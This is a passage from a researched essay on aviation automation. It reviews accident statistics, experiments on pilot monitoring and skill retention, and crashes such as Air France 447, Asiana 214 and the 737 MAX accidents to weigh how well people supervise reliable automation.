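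These figures don't establish that electronic cockpits made flying more dangerous, because the two groups of aircraft were used differently. Flying schools used more of the conventional aircraft, for short flights with many take-offs and landings. Accidents on such flights often happen at low speed and leave survivors. Owners of the electronic versions made longer trips and spent more time in cloud. The NTSB warned that these differences had probably affected the results, and the fatal accident rates are based on few accidents. But the pilots of the electronic aircraft that crashed had more experience and higher qualifications on average, which should have helped them.

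The equipment may also have encouraged pilots to attempt harder flights. Hennig (2012), in an industry presentation to the NTSB, suggested this as a reason electronic cockpits seemed to reduce terrain accidents without improving the overall safety record. If so, pilots offset some of the added safety by flying in worse weather.

Training was also a weakness. The FAA's written tests for pilots had no questions about electronic displays, which could fail in unfamiliar ways. On a flight over New Mexico in 2007, a blocked air-pressure tube left the pilot without readings for airspeed, altitude and rate of climb. In a conventional cockpit, the same blockage would have affected only the airspeed reading. The NTSB concluded that pilots needed training on the specific equipment in their aircraft, and recommended wider use of simulators to practise handling equipment failures.

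A later AOPA study of 20,000 light aircraft also found no overall fall in accident rates. According to the magazine Flying, aircraft with electronic cockpits had more accidents during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings. Better equipment alone therefore did not clearly make light aircraft safer, at least in the first years after it arrived.

### Evidence about the autopilot itself

The best indirect evidence for the autopilot comes from approaches to land. On a precision approach, the crew or the autopilot follows continuous sideways and vertical guidance, usually from an instrument landing system's radio beams. A non-precision approach has no vertical beam, so the crew have to work out the descent themselves, often in steps, levelling off at a minimum altitude until they pass a certain point. If they descend too early, they may fly into a hill. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007)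 reported that such stepped approaches account for over half of all terrain accidents and serious incidents.

In the Flight Safety Foundation's study of airports, researchers identified 27 accidents in about 1.04 million non-precision approaches (26 per million) and 35 in about 11.4 million precision approaches (3.1 per million), a ratio of about 8.5. The published risk ratio is 5.2 (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 6.9) because the researchers divided the non-precision approaches' share of the accidents, 44%, by their share of all approaches, 8.3%. Both ratios are approximate because the type of approach was unknown in another 57 accidents.

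Airports with precision equipment usually have other advantages, such as radar that lets controllers monitor the approach. Radar is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because all 28 North American accidents in the study occurred at airports with approach radar, and the published risk ratio for North America was still 5.8. But the researchers stress that they found an association, which does not prove that the type of approach caused the difference.

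Even if vertical guidance caused the whole difference, the autopilot might account for only part of it. Pilots can follow the same beams by hand, and the comparison does not separate those flights from the ones on autopilot. It supports the more limited claim that crews make fewer fatal mistakes when a system gives them a continuous path than when they have to construct the descent themselves. An autopilot can then follow that path without tiring.

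A more direct test would compare lone pilots flying in cloud with and without an autopilot, since a lone pilot has nobody to share the work. Accident rates for such flights are usually split by day and night or by number of pilots, not by autopilot use. The closest evidence is an earlier AOPA study of light aircraft with a multifunction display, satellite navigation and an autopilot. FlightGlobal reported that these aircraft had substantially fewer accidents from manoeuvring and from running out of fuel. The study did not separate the autopilot's effect from that of the other equipment, and a fuel display is a more obvious reason for the fall in fuel accidents.

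Generation 2 is the only generation whose main advance was a better autopilot, and its last published fatal accident rate is 55% below generation 1's. However, more than 25 years of other improvements separate the two rates, so they cannot show how much the autopilot contributed. It probably helped by holding altitude reliably and freeing the crew to navigate and check their position, but nobody has isolated its effect.

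This weakens the argument that safer flying shows the benefits of supervised automation. Terrain warning and flight envelope protection guard against the crew's errors, whereas the crew must supervise the autopilot. The clearest gains in the accident record are therefore more direct evidence for automatic emergency braking than for a car that steers itself while the driver watches.

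## How well people watch reliable automation and keep their skills

An autopilot that needs supervision makes flying safer only if the crew notice its errors and can still fly and navigate when it stops working. Psychologists have doubted both since the early 1980s. In their experiments, experienced pilots miss a substantial share of the events they should be watching for, and pilots' thinking skills seem to fade more than their hand-flying skills. But these experiments don't measure how often crews miss dangerous autopilot errors on real flights.

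### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). Engineers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand. The operators are left mostly with watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people badly prepared for both tasks. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

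Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

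Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like a beginner, and usually has to take over when something is wrong and the task demands more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. In plants run by hand, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

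Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors were relying on skills they had learned through manual control, which later generations would never acquire. Her remedies included alarms, simulator practice, a short period of manual control in each shift, and automation that fails obviously. She thought only an automatic response could handle failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

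She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to human factors, the profession of designing work around people. Its practitioners tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although their training, procedures and automation would seldom succeed if workers did not adapt.

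Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier research and gives no figures for how often supervisors fail. Her half-hour limit on attention comes from studies of people who did nothing but watch, which airline pilots rarely do.

### Why better automation may have less ready supervisors

Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them), describes an "automation conundrum". *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) quotes her as saying that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its operators are to know critical information and be "able to take over manual control when needed". Her review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) sets out the evidence from several decades of research.

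Endsley's slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, list several causes of poor monitoring. People check automation less as they come to trust it. Automation can also remove information that manual control provides, as when an airliner's thrust levers stay still while the power changes. People who only observe a process also take in less than people who act on it.

Endsley's conundrum predicts that people become worse at supervising automation as it improves, but not how much worse. Accidents become more common only if the share of errors that supervisors miss grows faster than the number of errors falls, and only experiments can show whether it does.

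### Detecting failures in the laboratory

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether people check automation less when it behaves consistently. They gave 24 adults a simplified flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions. The researchers warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to respond.

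Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the computer caught 14 in every block, and for others it caught nine in every block. For the rest it alternated between 14 and nine. People with a consistent computer and people with an alternating one did not differ significantly in the first block, but from the second block on, the alternating group caught significantly more of the malfunctions the computer missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the consistent group's rate stayed low. In the last two of the 12 blocks, the researchers switched off the computer's detection. The consistent group then improved but did not catch up.

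The number of failures cannot explain this difference, because the alternating computer missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, the same as the average across the two consistent versions. The researchers suggest that people who repeatedly see the same performance form their opinion of the automation early and then stop questioning it. This is a form of automation complacency, which means checking automation too little because it has usually been right.

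The experiment supports Endsley only in part. Consistency mattered, but the level of reliability made no measurable difference. In the consistent group, people whose computer missed two malfunctions per block did not do significantly worse than people whose computer missed seven. With 24 people spread over several versions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even the better computer missed one malfunction in eight, so the result is weak evidence about automation that fails once in thousands of hours.

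Complacency also depended on whether people had other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In a simulated air traffic control task, other researchers found no evidence that a computer aid with occasional failures made people less alert or worse at spotting conflicts, although they had expected it to.

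These participants were not professionals, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

### How much of the task the automation takes over

Automation can collect information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of the same task. They measured the effect on performance with a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse.

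| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

People therefore tended to perform better with more automation while it worked, but worse after it failed. The decline after failure was less consistent, since only five of the nine experiments found it and three found no effect. The correlations measure how consistently performance changed, not how much, so they do not show whether the gains outweigh the losses.

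The losses were most consistent when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although this figure appears to come from only two experiments. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar pattern in a simulated combat task. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than when the computer did everything.

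An aircraft autopilot is on the less favourable side of this boundary because it both chooses and carries out control movements. But most of the 18 experiments tested students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in complex real work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and that researchers should study complex systems directly.

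### What pilots think about while the automation flies

For *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and psychologist Jonathan Schooler had 18 Boeing 747-400 airline pilots fly an arrival into New York in a simulator. The pilots could let the flight management system handle the descent or direct it themselves step by step through simpler autopilot modes. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else, such as dinner.

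| Situation | Task at hand | The flight more generally | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot directing the descent | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Flight management system handling it | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a required altitude or speed | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the requirements | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Entering or changing settings | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not touching the settings | 24% | 52% | 25% |

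Handing more of the descent over to automation gave pilots more time to think ahead, as its supporters hope. Pilots' minds wandered when the flight was going well, but no more often when they used more automation. The comparison between levels of automation is weak because the pilots chose how much to use and only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots directing the descent.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) made a fairer comparison by choosing which equipment 16 other airline pilots used. These pilots' minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. Using the autopilot made their minds wander more, but 20% is still below the roughly 30% of waking time that people in general spend thinking about something other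 than what they are doing.

*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) tested how well the same 16 pilots monitored a flight while a colleague flew. One of the monitoring pilot's duties is to call out when the aircraft is nearing an assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made all nine of theirs.

Interruptions were one reason pilots missed callouts. They made only 42% of the callouts that fell due while they were talking or using equipment, compared with 82% when they were free. But 20 of the 35 misses came when they were free, so interruptions don't fully explain the misses. Their minds wandered from the flight 36% of the time. When the flight had natural breaks between altitude changes, they mostly let their minds wander during the breaks and still made the callouts. Without such breaks, their minds wandered anyway and they missed more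 callouts.

Casner and Schooler found that pilots' monitoring did not decline over time, even though the stretches averaged 16.5 minutes and laboratory participants usually get worse within the first 15. The pilots rarely watched for more than a few minutes without interruption. Bainbridge's half-hour limit therefore poorly describes what goes wrong in a cockpit, although she was right that people monitor badly.

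Airlines treat callouts as a sign of how well a pilot is monitoring. A pilot can miss a callout without missing a malfunction, because the autopilot may level the aircraft correctly whether or not anyone speaks. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how many dangerous errors a crew would miss.

Perfect attention may be impossible, but a supervised system can outperform manual control without it. *Mission Impossible?*, UC Santa Barbara's report on the experiment, suggests that people may be inherently bad at watching computers work, however they are selected or trained. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible even in theory.

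### What pilots report about their own checking

Airline pilots describe themselves as much more careful than the pilots in the simulator were. In a survey published in AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana asked 273 pilots at one US airline how often they deliberately made various checks.

| Check | Pilots who said they made it at least 86% of the time |
|---|---|
| Compare the programmed route with the flight plan or clearance | 89% |
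| Confirm the correct runway where there are parallel ones | 86% |
| Watch the mode when starting a climb, descent or other manoeuvre | 76% |
| Back up certain programmed departure routes with basic instruments or mental arithmetic | 21% |
| Check the mode after an interruption | 20% |

Bhana attributes the pattern to the airline's manual. It contained emphatic instructions for both pilots to verify the route and the modes, but little guidance about checking the mode after an interruption. Its instructions for backing up a departure route were conditional and hard to follow. He concludes that clear written procedures reduce complacency.

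The survey cannot establish that knowing what the manual requires makes pilots more likely to do it, because pilots who know the requirements may also be more likely to say they follow them. The callout experiment gives a reason for caution, since experienced pilots missed a quarter of their altitude callouts, a standard written procedure, even with an experimenter sitting behind them.

The pilots' written comments are more useful as a list of ideas. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) quotes pilots who say each mode change aloud, ask the other pilot to confirm every entry, or watch the automation as they would "a bad copilot". Others choose simpler modes or switch off the flight director to stay involved. A third of the 105 comments on automation in general mentioned the loss of flying skills. Yet 85% of the pilots said they flew by hand as much as possible, and 69% were very confident that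 they could do so in any weather if the automation did not work as it should.

### Hand-flying and thinking skills

A pilot who notices a failure immediately may still handle it badly. To test this, Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with less and less help from automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, mostly in aircraft with flight management systems.

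The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and 15% when flying by hand without them. These differences were not statistically significant. During abandoned landings, a busy phase of flight, they missed the assigned speed in 38% of cases with the flight director and autothrottle but only 6% without them. Some of the errors may therefore come from trouble with partly automated flying rather than a loss of hand-flying skill.

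The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight management system. All 16 had trained to do this, but none still practised it. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

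The researchers also introduced false instrument readings and switched off the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked on a problem, but five did not compare that reading with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. In a very hard test where every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

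Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills by following along while the automation navigates, and lose them when they stop. The evidence is thin because the study had only 16 pilots, which gives the correlation a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.8. Less capable pilots may also simply be more easily distracted.

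The experiment also did not measure the pilots' skills before they flew automated aircraft, so it cannot prove that those skills declined. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. After four months without flying, newly trained pilots still handled the controls well but had forgotten many of the procedures.

### Why the skill studies disagree

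*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues in Germany, found clearer problems with hand-flying. The researchers tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers from a European airline. The autopilot failed during a simulated approach, and the pilots had to follow the runway's radio beams by hand without a flight director. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) went outside the limits for keeping a licence. The captains' typical deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers'.

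The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6. But the captains were also about 20 years older and flew the much heavier Airbus A340 instead of the A320, so lack of practice was only one possible cause.

Haslbeck and Hoermann separated some of these factors in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet predicted performance better than rank did. Recent practice also mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. The long-haul and short-haul pilots flew different aircraft, but this is still the best evidence that hand-flying becomes less precise without practice.

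*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports the harshest result. In this study of 30 US airline pilots, 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots flew five manoeuvres without a flight director, autothrottle or map, and an examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. The average grades ranged from just under 2.4 for flying a holding pattern to 3.2 for take-off. All 30 pilots had at least somewhat agreed that they could fly a similar set of manoeuvres on basic instruments alone.

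Differences between the tests explain much of the disagreement. Gillen took away the map as well as the flight director, so his pilots had to work out their position while flying by hand. Pilots in the hand-flying part of Casner and colleagues' test followed a programmed route. The low grades of Gillen's pilots may therefore partly reflect the weakness in navigation that Casner and colleagues found when they removed the flight management system.

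The studies also used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues used a tighter licensing limit and measured the average deviation. A pilot could therefore become noticeably less precise and still pass Casner's test. A pilot could also fail Gillen's standard without flying dangerously, because a grade of 3 stood for minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected.

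How the pilots were chosen probably mattered too. Those in the study by Casner and colleagues volunteered, and confident pilots may be more willing to volunteer. The German researchers picked pilots at random, and in the study of 57 pilots, the airline put the test on their work schedules.

Gillen found no difference between pilots of large and small airliners, which seems to contradict the German results. But his groups had only 12 and 18 pilots, and he used a coarse scale. He also notes that the large-airliner pilots had more experience with older, less automated cockpits, which may have offset their lack of recent landings.

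The studies suggest that experienced pilots can still control an airliner by hand, but less precisely if they rarely practise. Skills that automation replaces completely, such as keeping track of position without a map, are probably at greater risk. All these pilots had learned to fly by hand, so the results may be too optimistic for a generation that gets less of that training.

### What simulators cannot show

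The rarity of real failures is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment, because an afternoon of testing can't recreate years of trouble-free flying. In the gauge experiment, even the more reliable computer missed 12 malfunctions an hour. The 16 airline pilots had flown an average of 623 hours each in the previous year. At that rate, each would have faced almost 7,500 missed malfunctions a year.

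To show with 95% confidence that pilots miss fewer than 2% of errors, researchers would also need about 150 independent, unexpected errors with no misses. A pilot who has seen one hidden failure will watch for another, so a realistic test might need 150 different pilots.

Simulators can make pilots look better or worse than they are. Pilots in a simulator know that somebody is watching and expect something to go wrong. *Thoughts in Flight* concludes that its figures almost certainly understate how much pilots' minds wander on long, quiet flights. But in the skill tests by Casner and colleagues, the second pilot was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions, so the results describe one person working nearly alone. A normal crew would probably do better.

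### What helped people notice

Varying the automation's reliability had the clearest benefit, raising detection above 80% in the gauge experiment. An airline can hardly use that method directly. Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system deliberately designed to fail more often.

A safer way to add variety is to hand tasks back to the person occasionally. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. Automating one task helped people with the others, at least at first, and they performed no worse when they took the automated task back. The researchers did not test whether switching made people better at noticing failures.

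*Thoughts in Flight* describes a 2006 experiment by Casner on pilots who lose track of where they are when they use advanced navigation equipment. Even perfunctory talk about where they were and where they were going reversed the effect. This gives some support to the pilots in Bhana's survey who say mode changes aloud, although Casner measured awareness of position, not detection of failures.

Judging by the gap between 82% and 42% of callouts, fewer interruptions would also help, but pilots with nothing else to do start thinking about unrelated things. Keeping pilots involved in decisions may work better than either adding tasks or removing interruptions. Endsley also recommends automation simple enough for people to predict and displays that make every mode change obvious.

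Alarms probably help more than any of these measures on real flights. Casner and colleagues disabled the aircraft's failure warnings to test how well pilots would cope without them. But those warnings cover equipment faults, so they don't sound when a working autopilot follows a wrong instruction.

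## Accidents in which automation and crew failed together

Accident investigations examine failures that surprised real crews after years of routine flying, which simulators cannot reproduce. Flight recorders often let investigators reconstruct these flights to the second. In each of the fatal accidents described here, the first problem was survivable. It became fatal because the pilots noticed it too late or could not work out what the automation was doing.

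### Air France 447: a sudden handover

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the captain went to rest shortly after 2:00 universal time and left two copilots at the controls. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, in light turbulence. A few minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure pressure to determine airspeed.

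| Universal time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust (Airbus's autothrottle). The copilot in the right seat takes over and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| About 2:10:36 | The left-hand display shows a valid speed again. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
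| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots also lost stall protection. The aircraft was stable, and they mainly needed to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the speed readings were reliable again. Instead, the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It left its flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

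The BEA concludes that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither mentioned the stall warning. They had rarely encountered that warning in training, and they may have thought it was false when it sounded twice, briefly, at the start. They may also have thought the aircraft was shaking because it was flying too fast, when it was stalling. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back several times, and may have made the pilot's nose-up commands look correct.

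The stall warning then became misleading. It depends on the angle of attack, which the computers treat as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The aircraft was now so slow that the warning stopped during the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

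Because the aircraft was so high, this crew had more than four minutes to respond, but recovery was easiest in the first minute, when they were most confused. The BEA criticises the assumption behind the aircraft's certification and procedures that a surprised crew will control the flight path at once, diagnose the fault and find the right checklist. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

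Airbus, Air France and regulators knew that ice crystals could block the probes. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths. As a result, they overlooked that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. Air France had begun replacing the probes, and finished the work on the first aircraft two days before the crash.

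### Turkish Airlines 1951: a faulty altimeter

A fault that goes unnoticed at first can give a crew more time than a sudden handover, but only if they discover it. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The captain was instructing a first officer who was new to the route, while a safety pilot observed them (Lacagnina, 2010, *Automation at Odds*).

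At about 1,950 feet, the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed and showed −8 feet (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). The autothrottle relied on this altimeter, so it cut the thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot kept following the radio beam to the runway, raising the nose to stay on the beam as the aircraft slowed.

The autothrottle thus caused the loss of speed it was meant to prevent, and the autopilot hid one consequence by tracking the beam accurately, which kept the aircraft on the correct path. The pilots may also have expected low thrust, because controllers had brought them in high and close to the runway, where an aircraft often needs idle thrust to lose height.

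The crew added thrust only when the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated just below 500 feet. By then the aircraft was too low to recover. A normal descent from 1,950 feet to that height takes roughly one and a half to two minutes, so the crew had time to notice the falling speed. Four crew members and five passengers died.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the board's final report attributed the accident to a "convergence of circumstances" involving the controllers' handling of the approach, the altimeter and the crew's departure from procedures. The pilots ignored or dismissed signs that they should abandon the landing. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that the flight recorder showed earlier problems with the altimeter.

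The third pilot did not save the aircraft, perhaps because all three made the same mistaken assumption about the low thrust.

### Asiana 214: confusion about who controlled the speed

The automation worked as designed when Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The Boeing 777 was on a visual approach, in which pilots judge the path largely by eye. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, which reproduces the NTSB's summary, says the crew agreed to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway and then mismanaged the descent.

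The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode he expected to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the selected altitude was higher than its own. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controls speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, and the pilot flying believed the autothrottle would still maintain speed.

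Researchers use the term "mode confusion" for a false belief about what the automation is set to do. The crew's mode confusion lasted a little over a minute. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the usual visual cues were deceptive for part of the descent, while the speed was already falling quickly. The thrust levers at idle and the high rate of descent should have warned the crew. By the time they tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away, and it struck a seawall. Three passengers died, but 99% of the people on board survived.

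The NTSB found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control and that the crew had not monitored their speed adequately. According to Aerossurance's *Asiana Accident at San Francisco 6 July 2013*, the NTSB also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for poorly explaining a complex system, which made such an error more likely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems" but also that automation has made aviation safer.

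Mode errors are a recurring problem. A working group of regulators, industry experts and researchers reviewed 26 earlier accidents for the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). Investigators had identified mode selection errors in seven of them (27%). The group chose these accidents for their relevance to automation and related flying skills, so they are not a random sample.

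The group also analysed observers' notes from ordinary flights and found that calling out and cross-checking modes did not fully protect crews from confusion. Pilots who avoided it had usually worked out beforehand what a mode would do. On Asiana 214, a pilot who read "hold" aloud would also have needed to know that it meant the pilots had to control the speed themselves.

### The 737 MAX: software that trusted one sensor

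Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months because of software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Albright (2019), in *Case study Lion Air 610*, explains that the model's larger engines affected its stability in rare situations. Boeing added MCAS to deal with this without a new type certificate or extra pilot training. If the angle of attack appeared too high, the software lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail.

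MCAS operated only while a pilot was flying by hand and was not part of the autopilot. Pilots did not switch it on or give it a target. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that on Lion Air Flight 610, MCAS got its data from only one angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. On 29 October 2018, the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after take-off from Jakarta. The crew countered it for several minutes but lost control less than 12 minutes into the flight, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, erroneous sensor data also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

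The crashes matter for supervision because Boeing had relied on pilots to correct a malfunction, expecting them to treat it like a known fault in the trim system. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming a response within three seconds, and had not considered repeated false activations. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and the investigators concluded that the pilots did not understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it. Boeing had in effect assumed that pilots were very likely to catch a malfunction in a system it had not told the Lion Air crew about.

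MCAS resembled automatic emergency braking more than an autopilot in that it intervened while a person was in control. Its mistaken interventions were dangerous because they were forceful and repeated, and its reliance on a single sensor made them more likely.

The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had similar problems but landed safely, which kept the fault out of the accident statistics. Their entry in the maintenance record was incomplete, engineers did not fix the fault, and the next crew received an aircraft with the same defect. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators blamed both the design and poor pilot training.

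### Qantas 72 and other recoveries

Pilots have also landed aircraft safely after the flight computers gave dangerous commands. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the problem to one of three units that supply the flight computers with speed, attitude and angle of attack. The unit started sending false values in short bursts. The autopilot soon disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them spurious.

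Two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched down and lost 650 feet. The flight-control computers had accepted false angle-of-attack readings and commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

Three sources of data should have protected the aircraft. If one reading differed sharply from the others, the computers discarded it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. That method failed when two bursts of bad data came 1.2 seconds apart. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Airbus later redesigned the software.

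The pilots returned to 37,000 feet and began working through the fault messages. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft pitched down again and lost about 400 feet. They could not rule out a third dive, so they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. The bureau called their response "timely and appropriate".

The pilots worked skilfully under great uncertainty, but that does not prove they prevented a crash. The bureau thought it very unlikely that the software flaw could have caused a worse outcome. The case also shows a limit of human supervision, because the first dive injured people before any pilot could have stopped it. The crew could only deal with the consequences and prepare for another dive.

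The PARC/CAST group's report lists other recoveries for which crews had no complete procedure. In August 2005, software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth allowed the flight computer and autopilot to use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documents had no specific instructions for the upset that followed, but the crew landed safely.

Investigators identified equipment malfunctions in more than half of the 20 serious incidents that the group reviewed, but in only 15% of the 26 accidents. The group notes that authorities often choose to investigate an incident because it involved an unusual malfunction. The difference may therefore reflect which incidents they investigate as much as how well crews handle malfunctions.

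### Why accident files cannot give a failure rate

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) is often cited for the claim that pilots monitor badly. It covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The NTSB identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. Thirty-one of the 37 accidents (84%) involved at least one such failure. In one accident, the captain did not relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance from the airport, and the rest of the crew did not challenge this effectively.

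The study examined only flights that crashed, so the 84% doesn't measure how often pilots miss errors. Suppose crews make a million errors that would each cause an accident if nobody corrected them. There will be 1,000 accidents if crews catch 99.9% of the errors, and 100,000 if they catch 90%. In both cases, every accident involves an error that nobody caught in time, so an investigator who reads only the accident files would find a monitoring failure in all of them.

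Calculating a rate would require knowing how many errors crews corrected on flights that landed safely. The study also did not always make clear whether the second pilot had missed an error or had noticed it and said nothing. More alarms might help a pilot who misses an error but would do little for one who notices it and stays silent. Many of the errors concerned a colleague's flying or decisions, not the automation.

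### What crews catch on ordinary flights

Airlines collect some of the missing data by placing trained observers in the cockpit on routine flights. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group obtained results from 9,155 such flights around the world. In its analysis, "automation errors" are mistakes that crews made in using the automation, such as entering the wrong data or selecting the wrong mode, rather than faults in the equipment.

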